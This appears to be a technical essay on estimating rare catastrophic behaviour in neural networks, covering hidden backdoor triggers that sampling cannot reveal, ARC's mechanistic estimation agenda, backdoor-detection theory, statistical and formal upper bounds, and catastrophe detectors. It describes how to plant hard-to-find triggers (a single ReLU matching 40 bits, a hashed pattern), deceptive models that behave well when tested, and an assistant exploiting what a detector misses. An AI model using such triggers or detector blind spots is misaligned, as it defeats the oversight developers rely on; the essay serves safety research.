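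## Rare triggers that ordinary samples do not reveal

The strongest theoretical objection to extrapolation is that two networks can give identical samples of activations or logits and still produce a harmful output at very different rates. No method that extrapolates from those samples can be accurate for both networks, however well the fitted distribution matches the data.

### Two networks with the same samples

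Suppose a network produces a harmful output with probability 10^-20, and every input includes 40 random bits. We can add a trigger to this network with a single ReLU unit that compares the 40 bits with a secret pattern. The unit's input is the number of matching bits minus 39.5, so the unit is active only when all 40 match. A random input matches with probability 2^-40, or about 10^-12. When the unit is active, the next layer raises the harmful output's logit enough to force that output.

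A sample of 65,536 random inputs, the budget in Wu and Hilton's benchmark, has about a 6 × 10^-8 chance of including a full match. Even the 4.3 billion inputs they used to measure true probabilities would have only a 0.4 per cent chance. On any sample without a match, both networks have exactly the same logits, and therefore the same sampled means, covariances and higher cumulants. An estimator that uses only those logits must give the same answer for both networks. Since the true probabilities are 10^-20 and 10^-12, that answer is wrong by a factor of at least 10,000 for at least one of them.

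The trigger changes the true cumulants, taken over all possible inputs, only slightly. Suppose the harmful output's logit normally needs to rise by about nine standard deviations to exceed the others, and the trigger raises it by 15. The trigger then shifts the mean by about 10^-11 standard deviations and the excess kurtosis by about 5 × 10^-8. Detecting this change in kurtosis would take around 10^16 samples, 10,000 times as many as it takes to see the trigger. Only cumulants of about the tenth order and above change substantially.

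A rare trigger matters only if the network's ordinary mechanisms produce the harmful output even more rarely. In that case, an accurate fit to the ordinary behaviour underestimates the risk, by a factor of 100 million in this example. If the ordinary mechanisms already produced the output with probability 10^-9, the trigger would raise the total by only 0.1 per cent.

### Why a better tail does not help

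When a fitted distribution has the wrong tail shape, more data can reveal the problem through skewness or kurtosis, and a heavier-tailed distribution can reduce the error, but neither remedy works for a hidden trigger. A heavier tail raises the estimate equally for the network with the trigger and the one without it. If a Student-t distribution gave 10^-12, the estimate would be right for the network with the trigger and 100 million times too high for the other. More data doesn't help until the sample approaches 10^12 inputs, and by then the auditor can estimate the probability by counting harmful outputs, without fitting a distribution.

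The trigger is also hard to find by searching. An input that matches 39 of the 40 bits has the same logits in both networks, and the gradient through an inactive ReLU unit is zero. The importance-sampling methods that did best on the small-model benchmark would therefore have no signal to guide them toward the trigger.

An auditor who recorded the new unit's input as well as its output would do better. The input has a mean of −19.5 and a standard deviation of 3.2 across runs. A Gaussian fitted to it gives a probability of 3.5 × 10^-10 that the unit is active, which is nearly 400 times too high because the number of matches has a limited range. The auditor could calculate the exact probability by reading the weights. They would find 40 weights of equal size and a threshold that only a full match can pass, so they could multiply 40 independent probabilities of 1/2.

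### Estimating from the mechanism

The Alignment Research Center wants to automate this kind of reasoning, so that an estimator finds the separate conditions for a catastrophe inside the network and multiplies their probabilities. ARC also argues that the estimates need not be very accurate. A harmless system is unlikely to take a complex catastrophic action by accident. A deceptive system, which behaves well only when it judges that it is being tested, will sometimes judge wrongly, so its probability of catastrophe should be much higher than a harmless system's, even if both are tiny. A rough estimate could therefore distinguish the two.

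However, the analysis has to connect different parts of the network. ARC describes a network in which one layer computes a pseudorandom bit from the input, and the next layer computes the same bit again and checks that the two agree. They always agree, but a method that models one layer at a time treats them as independent and estimates a 50 per cent chance of agreement. The error could be far larger for a trigger. If a network computed the same bit in 40 places and fired when all 40 copies were 1, treating the copies as independent would give a probability of about 10^-12 when the true probability was 1/2.

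In another of ARC's examples, a function is equally likely to be 0 on every input or 1 on exactly one of N inputs, and no feasible computation can determine which. ARC considers 1/(2N) a reasonable estimate of the probability that a random input gives 1, although this is half the true value if such an input exists and too high if it doesn't. But a method that models only activations some real input could produce must output 0 unless such an input is known to exist. ARC concludes that an estimator should work from summary properties, such as moments, even if no actual distribution has all of them.

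### Random functions and rigged ones

Wu and Hilton's hash-function example shows the advantage of such estimates when searching for an input is infeasible. Treating the hash as random works there because the function has no special connection to the chosen output.

The same reasoning fails if someone built the function to hit the target. Suppose the triggered network stores the SHA-256 hash of the secret pattern instead of the pattern itself. On each input, it hashes the 40 bits and fires if the result equals the stored value. If we again treat the hash as random, the estimated probability of firing is 2^-256. But the designer computed the stored value from a real 40-bit pattern, so the true probability is at least 2^-40, which is about 10^65 times the estimate.

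An auditor could uncover this trigger by hashing all 10^12 possible patterns. With a 128-bit pattern, that search would be infeasible, and the auditor could not tell whether the stored value came from a real pattern or was a random number. Such a trigger would almost never fire by chance, but it would be dangerous because someone who knew the pattern could supply it.

ARC makes a similar point with logical formulas. Each clause is true unless three true-or-false variables take one particular combination of values, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. For a formula with 207 clauses, assuming independence gives a probability of (7/8)^207, or about 10^-12, that all the clauses are true. This is exactly the average over formulas chosen at random, but it can be very wrong for a particular formula. If every clause is satisfied whenever one particular variable is true, the actual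 probability is at least 1/2. The estimate can also be too high. Eight clauses on the same three variables can each rule out a different combination, so that all eight are never true at once, but assuming independence gives a probability of 34 per cent.

Training selects a network's weights for their behaviour, so ARC accepts that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate. It hopes the training process contains the information needed to correct the estimate, because that process selected the weights.

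### The case that the general problem is too hard

*Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* introduces a series of posts written in 2025 by David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He considers low-probability estimation extremely hard and possibly impossible, and doubts that ARC's version of it will become useful.

One of his objections is that properties of real inputs may be correlated. Suppose that a model behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, all three would appear together with probability 8 × 10^-12. If the same prompts tend to have all three, the true probability could be as high as 2 × 10^-4, or 25 million times greater. The correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so even a perfect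 analysis of the model might not reveal it.

Matolcsi also asks how anyone could estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least a hundred words and ends with a threat to kill the user. A huge number of unlikely stories could lead to that ending, and if the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds. According to him, ARC usually replies that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge, but he says he never worked out exactly what this standard means. If it means extracting the model's belief about when it will act, he thinks this is just the older problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

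Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it is given the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The model can check a proposed factorisation by multiplication, but testers can't produce the correct factors. The probability that a random 1,024-bit number is one of them is about 10^-308. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of bad behaviour on such random inputs would therefore be too small to serve as a warning or to help train the behaviour away.

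Hilton's partial answer is to define an input distribution without being able to sample from it. An auditor could specify "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros" and use the model's structure to estimate its behaviour on them. For RSA-2048, the auditor would specify inputs that contain the correct factors, on which the model's probability of catastrophe is 1, but someone would first have to think of RSA-2048. For less exotic triggers, such as the year 2032, Hilton suggests randomising the details of fake news articles, including the president's name, so that at least a few would activate the trigger. ARC concedes that testers could still miss a trigger they don't know about or can't construct.

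In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer gives his own view of the programme and replies to the objection about real inputs. He argues that training might select weights that fool a model's developers, but that the world's data has not been selected to fool them, except where someone has deliberately poisoned it. Developers could therefore learn the input distribution from samples and use structural analysis only for the model. They could then measure how often the three properties occur together in prompts, but they would still need an assumption about any combination too rare to sample.

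### When a defender can recognise a planted trigger

Some of these questions have precise answers if we assume that an attacker planted the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and a function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. The game draws a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
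3. The attacker chooses a function f* that differs from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which.

Both functions must belong to a known class, such as decision trees below a certain size, and the defender can inspect the whole function.

If computation is unlimited, the best defender fails with a probability of order dε, where d is the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. With ε = 10^-12 and d equal to a billion, the constants in the proof give a failure probability of at most about 1.5 per cent. Rarer triggers are therefore easier to recognise once they appear, although they are harder to find by sampling.

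The defender in the proof learns a fresh copy of the function from random examples of its answers. The examples usually miss the trigger, so the copy lacks the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote on the input being checked. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger. The proof shows that detection is possible in principle, but at ε = 10^-12 it uses about 2 × 10^11 examples for each vote.

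The guarantee also requires the trigger to be random. Christiano and colleagues show that an attacker who knew the trigger before choosing f could sometimes make the two cases look identical, leaving the defender to guess. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker, or a model, that chooses a convenient trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048.

An efficient defender exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, none exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which are roughly the programs that run in a reasonable time. The proof relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can feasibly work out how it was written. Even given the trigger and the full program, an efficient defender can do almost no better than guess.

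Decision trees are a much easier case. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf that is 40 checks deep with probability 2^-40, so in a tree with a million leaves, at most about one random input in a million gets to that depth or beyond. The defender can therefore reject any input whose leaf is too deep. One can also calculate the exact probability of a harmful output by adding the probabilities of the harmful leaves.

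An auditor estimating a probability has a harder task than this defender because the auditor isn't given the trigger. Christiano and colleagues describe a 2022 result for that setting by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir. It shows how an attacker can plant a backdoor so that no feasible computation can distinguish the altered model from the original, even with full access to the weights. No efficient estimator can give reliably different estimates for the two models, because that would distinguish them. In the worst case, the two-network argument therefore applies to estimators that use the weights as well as to those that use samples. These proofs concern deliberately constructed models and don't establish that ordinary training produces anything similar.

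### The matching sampling principle

In his October 2025 talk, Hilton described ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some "mechanistic" algorithm can estimate it at least as well. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main requirement is that the algorithm must never rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose someone tries a hundred inputs to a function of n bits, and it outputs 1 on all of them. Sampling would estimate the function's average output as 1. A mechanistic algorithm that started with an estimate of 0 would revise it to 100/2^n, unless the function's structure gave a reason to expect more 1s.

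In the Alignment Research Center's fuller statement, the estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure, which can be about as long as the weights themselves. It can take about as long as n runs of the network, and its mean squared error can be no larger than that of sampling with n runs,

Var(output) / n.

To prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC requires this accuracy on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

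Hilton said that one can't necessarily tell efficiently whether a model has a backdoor, so the estimator may need the explanation to point out the hidden trigger. He hopes the estimator could then estimate the probability. He added that ARC had not shown the principle to hold for realistic transformers.

For very rare events, the error limit in the principle is too weak to be useful. If the harmful output has a small probability p, the variance is about p, so the limit on squared error is about p/n. An estimate of zero has a squared error of p², which is within this limit whenever p is below about 1/n. For the triggered network and 65,536 runs, every estimate from zero to about 4 × 10^-9 meets the limit. An estimator could therefore meet it and still fail to distinguish the triggered network from the plain one. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the related point that guessing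 a combination lock never opens takes no work and has a tiny squared error.

ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on highly structured ones, including trained networks. This goes beyond the principle itself, and useful estimates of rare catastrophes depend on it being true.

The principle is also only that a suitable explanation exists. A stronger version is that an algorithm could build the explanation during training, in about the time training takes. Winer argues that the algorithm must build it during training because obfuscation could make a finished model's weights impossible to interpret, whereas an observer could record each new structure as training created it. ARC does not require the estimator to verify the explanation, so if the explanation left out a trigger, the estimator could underestimate the risk without any sign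 of a problem.

In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, someone who had returned to ARC writes that ARC's answers to most of the questions raised there have become clearer and easier to prove wrong. Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate, and writes that continued failure on simple examples "will be a huge red flag".

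## What an upper bound on catastrophic behaviour requires

A developer deciding whether to release a model would like an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. People use the word "bound" for three kinds of number, which offer very different levels of protection.

A best guess at the probability of a harmful output is the estimate that seems most reasonable given what someone knows about the network, but it can be too low by any amount. A statistical upper limit comes from a procedure that sets the limit too low in at most a stated share of cases, usually 5 per cent, whatever the true probability is. The procedure requires random samples from the input distribution and a reliable way to recognise a harmful output. A proof gives a limit that the probability cannot exceed if the proof's premises hold. It requires the network's weights, an exact description of the input distribution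 and a mathematical definition of harm.

Gaussian and independence estimates are best guesses. Parulekar and Liu say the same of their splitting method's estimates, which they describe as diagnostic evidence for an auditor to combine with other checks.

A confidence interval for a Gaussian estimate covers only sampling error, so its upper limit can fall below the true probability if the distribution isn't Gaussian. Suppose the threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, as estimated from a thousand samples. Assuming a Gaussian distribution, the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of exceeding the threshold is about 3.9 × 10^-9, four times the estimate. For the sum of a hundred exponential variables, the true probability at that distance is 37 times this limit.

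A proof can use either approximation if its assumption can also be proved. This was possible for the 40-bit trigger because the input distribution made the bits independent. Independence is still an assumption for the activations of a trained language model.

### The cost of an underestimate

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, OpenAI's figure for September 2026, and each user sends one relevant query a week. If each query leads to catastrophe with probability 10^-12, we should expect one catastrophe about every 16 years. If the probability is 10^-9, we should expect 1.2 a week, or about 62 a year.

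A developer whose estimate is too low by three orders of magnitude would expect 16 years of safe operation when the chance of a catastrophe in the first week is actually 70 per cent. With a Gaussian prior, the splitting method made errors at least this large on 11 of the 12 hex tokens tested.

Keeping the chance of any catastrophe in a year below 1 per cent would require a probability per query of about 1.6 × 10^-13 or less.

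### Testing without a failure

The simplest statistical limit makes no assumption about the network. If a model produces no harmful output in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which is about 3/n. For the benchmark's 65,536 samples, the limit is 4.6 × 10^-5. A limit of 10^-9 takes 3 billion clean trials, and 10^-12 takes 3 trillion. More confidence costs comparatively little, since the 99.9 per cent limit is about 6.9/n. A single harmful output raises the 95 per cent limit to about 4.7/n.

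Even safe use on this scale supports only a weak upper bound. After a week of 1.2 billion queries without a catastrophe, the 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe per query is 2.5 × 10^-9. At the same rate of use, that bound still allows an expected three catastrophes in the following week. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is below 1 per cent, the developer would need about 300 years without one at that rate.

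These limits also require that the trials come from the distribution the model will face in use, and that the developer finish changing the model before the test begins. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with a true failure probability of 3/n. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures in n trials, so the chance that at least one looks safe is 64 per cent.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed if every harmful input is at least M times as likely under the new distribution as under the original one. If k samples then produce no harmful outputs, the upper limit is 3/(kM), so a million samples would be enough for 10^-9 if M were 3,000. But the condition must hold for every harmful input, including kinds that nobody has thought of. The earlier example with two kinds of harmful response fails this condition, because the new distribution made the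 second kind a hundred times less likely.

A similar guarantee can cover the values inside a network. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates the range of these values from a sample. A result by the statistician Samuel Wilks then guarantees, at a chosen confidence, that at most a chosen fraction of inputs produce values outside that range. With a single upper limit set at the largest sampled value, it again takes about 3 billion samples to be 95 per cent confident that at most a fraction of 10^-9 of inputs exceed the limit.

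### Inequalities that replace the Gaussian

If we know only the mean and standard deviation of a quantity, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability that it lies k or more standard deviations above the mean:

P(X ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

At six standard deviations above the mean, Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 1/37, or 0.027, which is 27 million times the Gaussian probability. The mean and standard deviation alone can't give a tighter bound, because a variable that lies six standard deviations above its mean with probability 1/37, and a sixth of a standard deviation below it otherwise, reaches this one exactly. For the bound to fall to 10^-9, the threshold would have to be about 32,000 standard deviations above the mean.

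Cantelli's inequality can still be useful when the Gaussian approximation fails badly. For the earlier trained unit that fires on one input in a million, the threshold is 500 standard deviations above the mean. The inequality gives a bound of 4 × 10^-6, only four times the true probability, whereas the Gaussian approximation gave about 10^-54,000. However, this calculation uses the true standard deviation. A sample in which the unit never fired would have a standard deviation of zero, and the bound calculated from it would incorrectly be zero.

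Extra knowledge tightens the limit, as the table shows for a threshold six standard deviations above the mean.

| What we know about the quantity | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Its mean and variance | 0.027 |
| Also that its fourth moment equals a Gaussian's | 0.0023 |
| It is a sum of independent fair choices between 1 and −1 | 1.5 × 10^-8 |
| It is exactly Gaussian | 9.9 × 10^-10 |

The third row uses a Chernoff-type bound. The general form is

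P(X ≥ t) ≤ E[e^(sX)] / e^(st), for any s > 0.

This bound holds for any distribution, but we need the true expectation or a proven upper bound on it. If X reaches t with probability p, those outcomes contribute at least p × e^(st) to the expectation, so the true expectation never gives a bound below p. A sample in which X never reaches t leaves out this contribution, so a "bound" calculated from it can be lower than p.

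If X is a sum of independent terms with known ranges, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without an estimate of the expectation. The fair choices in the table are a favourable case, because no term is more than one standard deviation from its mean. If each term could be up to ten standard deviations from its mean in either direction, the bound at six standard deviations of the sum would be 0.84. The inequality doesn't apply to a sum over an activation's coordinates, because they aren't independent.

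If any one of several events would cause harm, the probability of harm is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. To use this union bound, the list of events must cover every way harm can occur, and each event's probability needs a valid upper bound. With a thousand events, keeping the sum to at most 10^-9 requires the individual bounds to average at most 10^-12.

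The problem is worse when harm requires several conditions at once, because without assumptions about how the conditions depend on each other, the upper bound is only the smallest of their probabilities (the Fréchet upper bound). The Alignment Research Center describes a hypothetical detector that flags an action when its internal representation is too large in 20 directions at once. If each large value comes from a feature that occurs with probability 1/100, assuming independence gives a 10^-40 probability of a flag, but the upper bound without that assumption is 0.01. At 1.2 billion queries a week, a probability of 0.01 would mean 12 million flagged actions.

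### Proofs for small networks

Formal verification can prove bounds on output probabilities, but so far only for modest networks and fairly common events. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes Gaussian inputs and divides the input space into boxes. For each box, the CROWN tool calculates limits on the network's output, which may show that every input in the box is safe or that every input is unsafe. The method then divides the undecided boxes further, starting with the most probable.

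The Gaussian here describes the inputs, so the probability of each box is exact. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of failure, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound.

Li and colleagues tested the method on nine networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The networks must not recommend "clear of conflict" for a specified range of inputs. The proven upper bounds on the probability of this error ranged from 1.5 to 8.7 per cent. Much of each bound came from undecided boxes. The method stopped dividing boxes with a probability below 10^-5, but at least 1,500 such boxes remained in every case.

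Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, handle larger networks by splitting the problem into two cases, one where a chosen ReLU unit is active and one where it is inactive. Within each case the unit is linear, which makes the output easier to bound. Their largest fully connected network for recognising handwritten digits has about ten million weights. They add a little Gaussian noise to an image and check whether the network keeps its correct answer with probability at least 95 per cent.

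| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 layers of 50 | 1.5 to 7.6 per cent of probability undecided |
| Rocket landing controller | 9 | 5 layers of 20 | 8 to 65 per cent undecided |
| Digit classifier | 784 | 10 layers of 1,024 | 57 per cent of cases settled within two minutes |

*The first two rows come from Li and colleagues, and the third from Wang and Tsiotras.*

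Wang and Tsiotras prove that their algorithm is correct and always finishes on ReLU networks. In their experiments, though, exact probabilities took too long to calculate, so they estimated them by random sampling, with more than 99.99 per cent confidence on nearly all problems. The published results are therefore statistical bounds, and they concern a failure rate of 5 per cent, which is 50 million times as high as 10^-9.

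The number of inputs is a major obstacle. Cutting each of nine inputs into ten intervals gives a billion boxes, and doing the same for 784 inputs gives 10^784. Li and colleagues avoid most of these cuts by focusing on the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, but they acknowledge that their method still has this growth in the worst case. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) proves bounds on the whole distribution of a network's output that converge to the true distribution, but leaves larger networks to future work. Language models add another difficulty because their inputs are sequences of discrete tokens, not small disturbances around one point.

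### Safety margins

Since proofs are infeasible for large models, a developer might multiply a best estimate of the probability by a safety factor. The size of the factor needed depends on how widely the estimation errors vary. On the small-model benchmark, the standard deviation of the error across tokens reached 1.8 orders of magnitude for the independence method and 3.1 for splitting.

Suppose that these errors, measured in orders of magnitude, are normally distributed with a mean of zero. To give an upper bound that holds for 95 per cent of tokens, the independence method's estimates would have to be multiplied by about 900, and those from splitting by about 130,000. For 99.9 per cent of tokens, the factors would be about 360,000 and 3.8 billion. Multiplying by 3.8 billion would turn an estimate of 10^-12 into a bound of about 0.004.

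The independence method tends to overestimate, which would reduce the factor it needs. The figure of 3.1 may also be inflated, because Parulekar and Liu added extra tokens in three of the ten settings, chosen because splitting had badly underestimated them. However, the calculation assumes that the errors are Gaussian, and a margin should protect against that assumption being wrong. Under Cantelli's inequality, which does not require Gaussian errors, covering 95 per cent of tokens at a standard deviation of 1.8 takes a factor of about 70 million.

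A developer can avoid assuming a shape for the distribution of errors by testing the method on tokens with known probabilities. If we draw 256 tokens at random from the same group, each is equally likely to have the worst underestimate. If we multiply the method's estimates by a factor large enough to correct the worst underestimate among the first 255, the estimate for the last token will therefore be high enough with a probability of at least 99.6 per cent. For the independence method on hex inputs to the two-layer model, the factor would have to be more than 14,000. This guarantee applies to a token drawn at random from the group. The developer cares about a particular catastrophe because it differs from ordinary outputs, so the method's error on it may be unlike any in the test.

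### Calibration on commoner events

Calibration would correct an estimator on events common enough to count, then apply the same correction to rarer ones. This can fail because the error can change with rarity. For the sum of a hundred exponential variables, the Gaussian estimate is too low by a factor of 2.04 at three standard deviations above the mean, where the true probability is 0.00275. Doubling every estimate nearly corrects that error, but the estimate at six standard deviations is still about 72 times too low.

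We could instead extrapolate the error. Cramér's first correction implies that the logarithm of the error grows with the cube of the distance, so the factor at six standard deviations should be 2.04 to the eighth power, or about 300. The resulting estimate is much better, though still too high by a factor of two. But this method works because we already know that the quantity is a sum of independent skewed terms. We don't know whether the cubic rule, or any other, holds for a trained network, and a hidden trigger may not affect the more common events at all.

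### Choosing the higher estimate

A method that usually overestimates probabilities can still badly underestimate the probability of a catastrophe, because its average error is a poor guide to its error on any one event. If its estimates are a hundred times too high for 99 events and a million times too low for the catastrophe, it still overestimates by nearly two orders of magnitude on average. On the benchmark, the independence method overestimated some probabilities and underestimated others.

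Penalising underestimates too heavily also favours useless answers. For catastrophic-risk audits, Parulekar and Liu suggest setting the asymmetry parameter α of their loss between 3 and 6. At α = 3, ignoring the small constant ε, the loss is (m − 1)²/2 for an estimate m times too low and (1 − 1/m)²/2 for one m times too high. The loss for an overestimate therefore never exceeds 0.5, which is also the loss for an estimate that is half the true value. An estimator that always gave a probability of 1 would score better than one whose estimates were always slightly less than half the true value. Its estimates of 1 would be valid upper bounds, but they would not help a developer choose between two models.

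Taking the largest of several estimates has a similar weakness. Suppose three methods each give too low a probability for one event in ten. All three will be too low on only one event in a thousand if their errors are independent, but on one in ten if they fail on the same events. A developer who counted on the lower rate would be relying on the presumption of independence again, this time for the methods' errors.

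The benchmark gives some reason to expect different methods to fail together. When underestimates are penalised heavily (α = 2), the independence and splitting methods both have their highest average loss on hex inputs to the two-layer model. These averages don't show whether the same tokens cause both losses. Two methods that extrapolate from the same activations would make the same error if those activations contained no sign of a trigger. Disagreement between methods is still a useful warning, since at least one of them must be wrong.

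### The catastrophe detector

The discussion so far has taken the definition of harm as given, but complex behaviour requires a way to decide which outputs count as harmful. The Alignment Research Center's proposal uses a catastrophe detector for this. In the proposal's example, an AI engineering assistant suggests actions for a project, and the detector checks whether an action would cause large-scale harm.

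ARC would use such a detector during training, to estimate how often the assistant would trigger it and to make that less likely. ARC would not use it to block dangerous actions as they arise, because ARC assumes that checking every output would be too expensive. Blocking an action could also be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe alternative.

The detector must have a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe the assistant might cause, and an assistant must be able to be useful while almost never triggering it. ARC says it does not yet know how to build such a detector. Its starting point is a weaker but trusted AI system with several advantages over the assistant. This system could take more time, question the assistant about its plan, run experiments and flag anything it did not understand.

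The detector's errors limit what any bound can show. If it catches each possible catastrophe with probability at least d, then

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(detector flags the output) / d.

With d = 0.1, a proven bound of 10^-10 on flagged outputs gives a bound of 10^-9 on catastrophes. With d = 10^-6, the same bound on catastrophes would require a bound of 10^-15 on flagged outputs. If the detector never flags some kind of catastrophe, no bound on flagged outputs limits that kind. If false alarms make it flag one output in a million, no valid bound on flagged outputs can be below about 10^-6, however safe the assistant is.

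A detector that catches only a small share of catastrophes could still serve ARC's main aim of telling deceptive assistants from harmless ones. But a deceptive assistant that knew what the detector always missed could cause harm while appearing safe.

### Training against an estimate

ARC proposes using the Gaussian approximation in training. A red team would choose the Gaussian input distribution with the highest estimated probability of catastrophe, and training would then change the model to lower that estimate. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, which corrects the model on individual harmful inputs, this method could act on a whole region of inputs without anyone finding a harmful one.

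Training can lower the estimate without lowering the risk. In the "tree" example, the Gaussian estimate was 10^-9. Suppose a separate mechanism makes the model output "tree" with probability 10^-7, too rarely to affect the measured mean and standard deviation. If training reduces the standard deviation of the logit gap from 2 to 1.5, the threshold moves from six to eight standard deviations away and the estimate falls to 6 × 10^-16, but the true probability is still about 10^-7.

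Merely choosing the model with the lowest estimate has a similar effect. If a thousand versions of a model all have a true probability of 10^-9, and the estimator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.8 orders of magnitude, the lowest estimate will typically be about 10^-15, purely because of those errors. Training searches through far more possible changes and favours those that lower the estimate.

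If training lowers a proven upper bound to 10^-9 and the proof still holds, the true probability is at most 10^-9, however the training achieved it. A statistical limit is also reliable after training if the developer tests the final model on fresh samples. With a best-guess estimate, the developer needs a check that played no part in training and doesn't share the estimator's errors. Even if the probability estimate were perfect, training might teach the model to cause harm in ways that the detector misses.

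### Best guesses against sound bounds

Critics of best-guess methods point to research on certified robustness, which tries to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. This research uses similar layer-by-layer calculations, and one critic's impression is that its results are very weak because the calculations lose too much information about the activations. This raises the question of why ARC's approach should do better.

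Defenders of Gaussian and independence approximations reply that they want a best guess, not a proof. A sound bound must hold even for the worst combination of errors at every layer, whereas a best guess can be made by assuming that most errors are unrelated and partly cancel.

Interval propagation, one of the simplest sound methods, tracks only the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. In a random ReLU network of width 256, with weights of variance 2/256, this range grows about ninefold at each layer, while the typical size of the values stays about the same. The range grows so fast because the method allows all the inputs to a unit to take their worst values together. After eight layers, it has grown by a factor of about 44 million, and the bound excludes almost nothing. CROWN's bounds are tighter, but they also loosen with depth.

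The defenders concede that their choice creates the opposite problem, which is how to tell whether an estimate is reasonable, especially after training against it. They hope a good estimator would become uncertain only where the model's own reasoning was uncertain. Having many layers doesn't by itself make a network's behaviour unpredictable, so something must keep errors from growing, and the estimator would have to capture it.

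A critic answers that doing so would require something close to understanding the input. Suppose a model plans to misbehave once someone factors RSA-2048, and runs N checks to confirm the news. An estimator that misses the checks' common cause underestimates the risk by a factor that grows exponentially with N. The critic expects this pattern to be fairly common in ordinary networks too, because they often combine many pieces of evidence for a single fact.

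The estimator could also overestimate the risk. A model might write fake instructions for a biological weapon in a science-fiction story but never give real ones. If the estimator can't distinguish the two, it will count the fake instructions as catastrophic behaviour.

The critic considers success fairly unlikely but doesn't claim that this makes the goal impossible, since training is itself an algorithm and it produced the model's understanding. The defender agrees that everything is not that likely to work out as hoped, and is open to learning some of the necessary facts by experiment and using an algorithm only for the final step.
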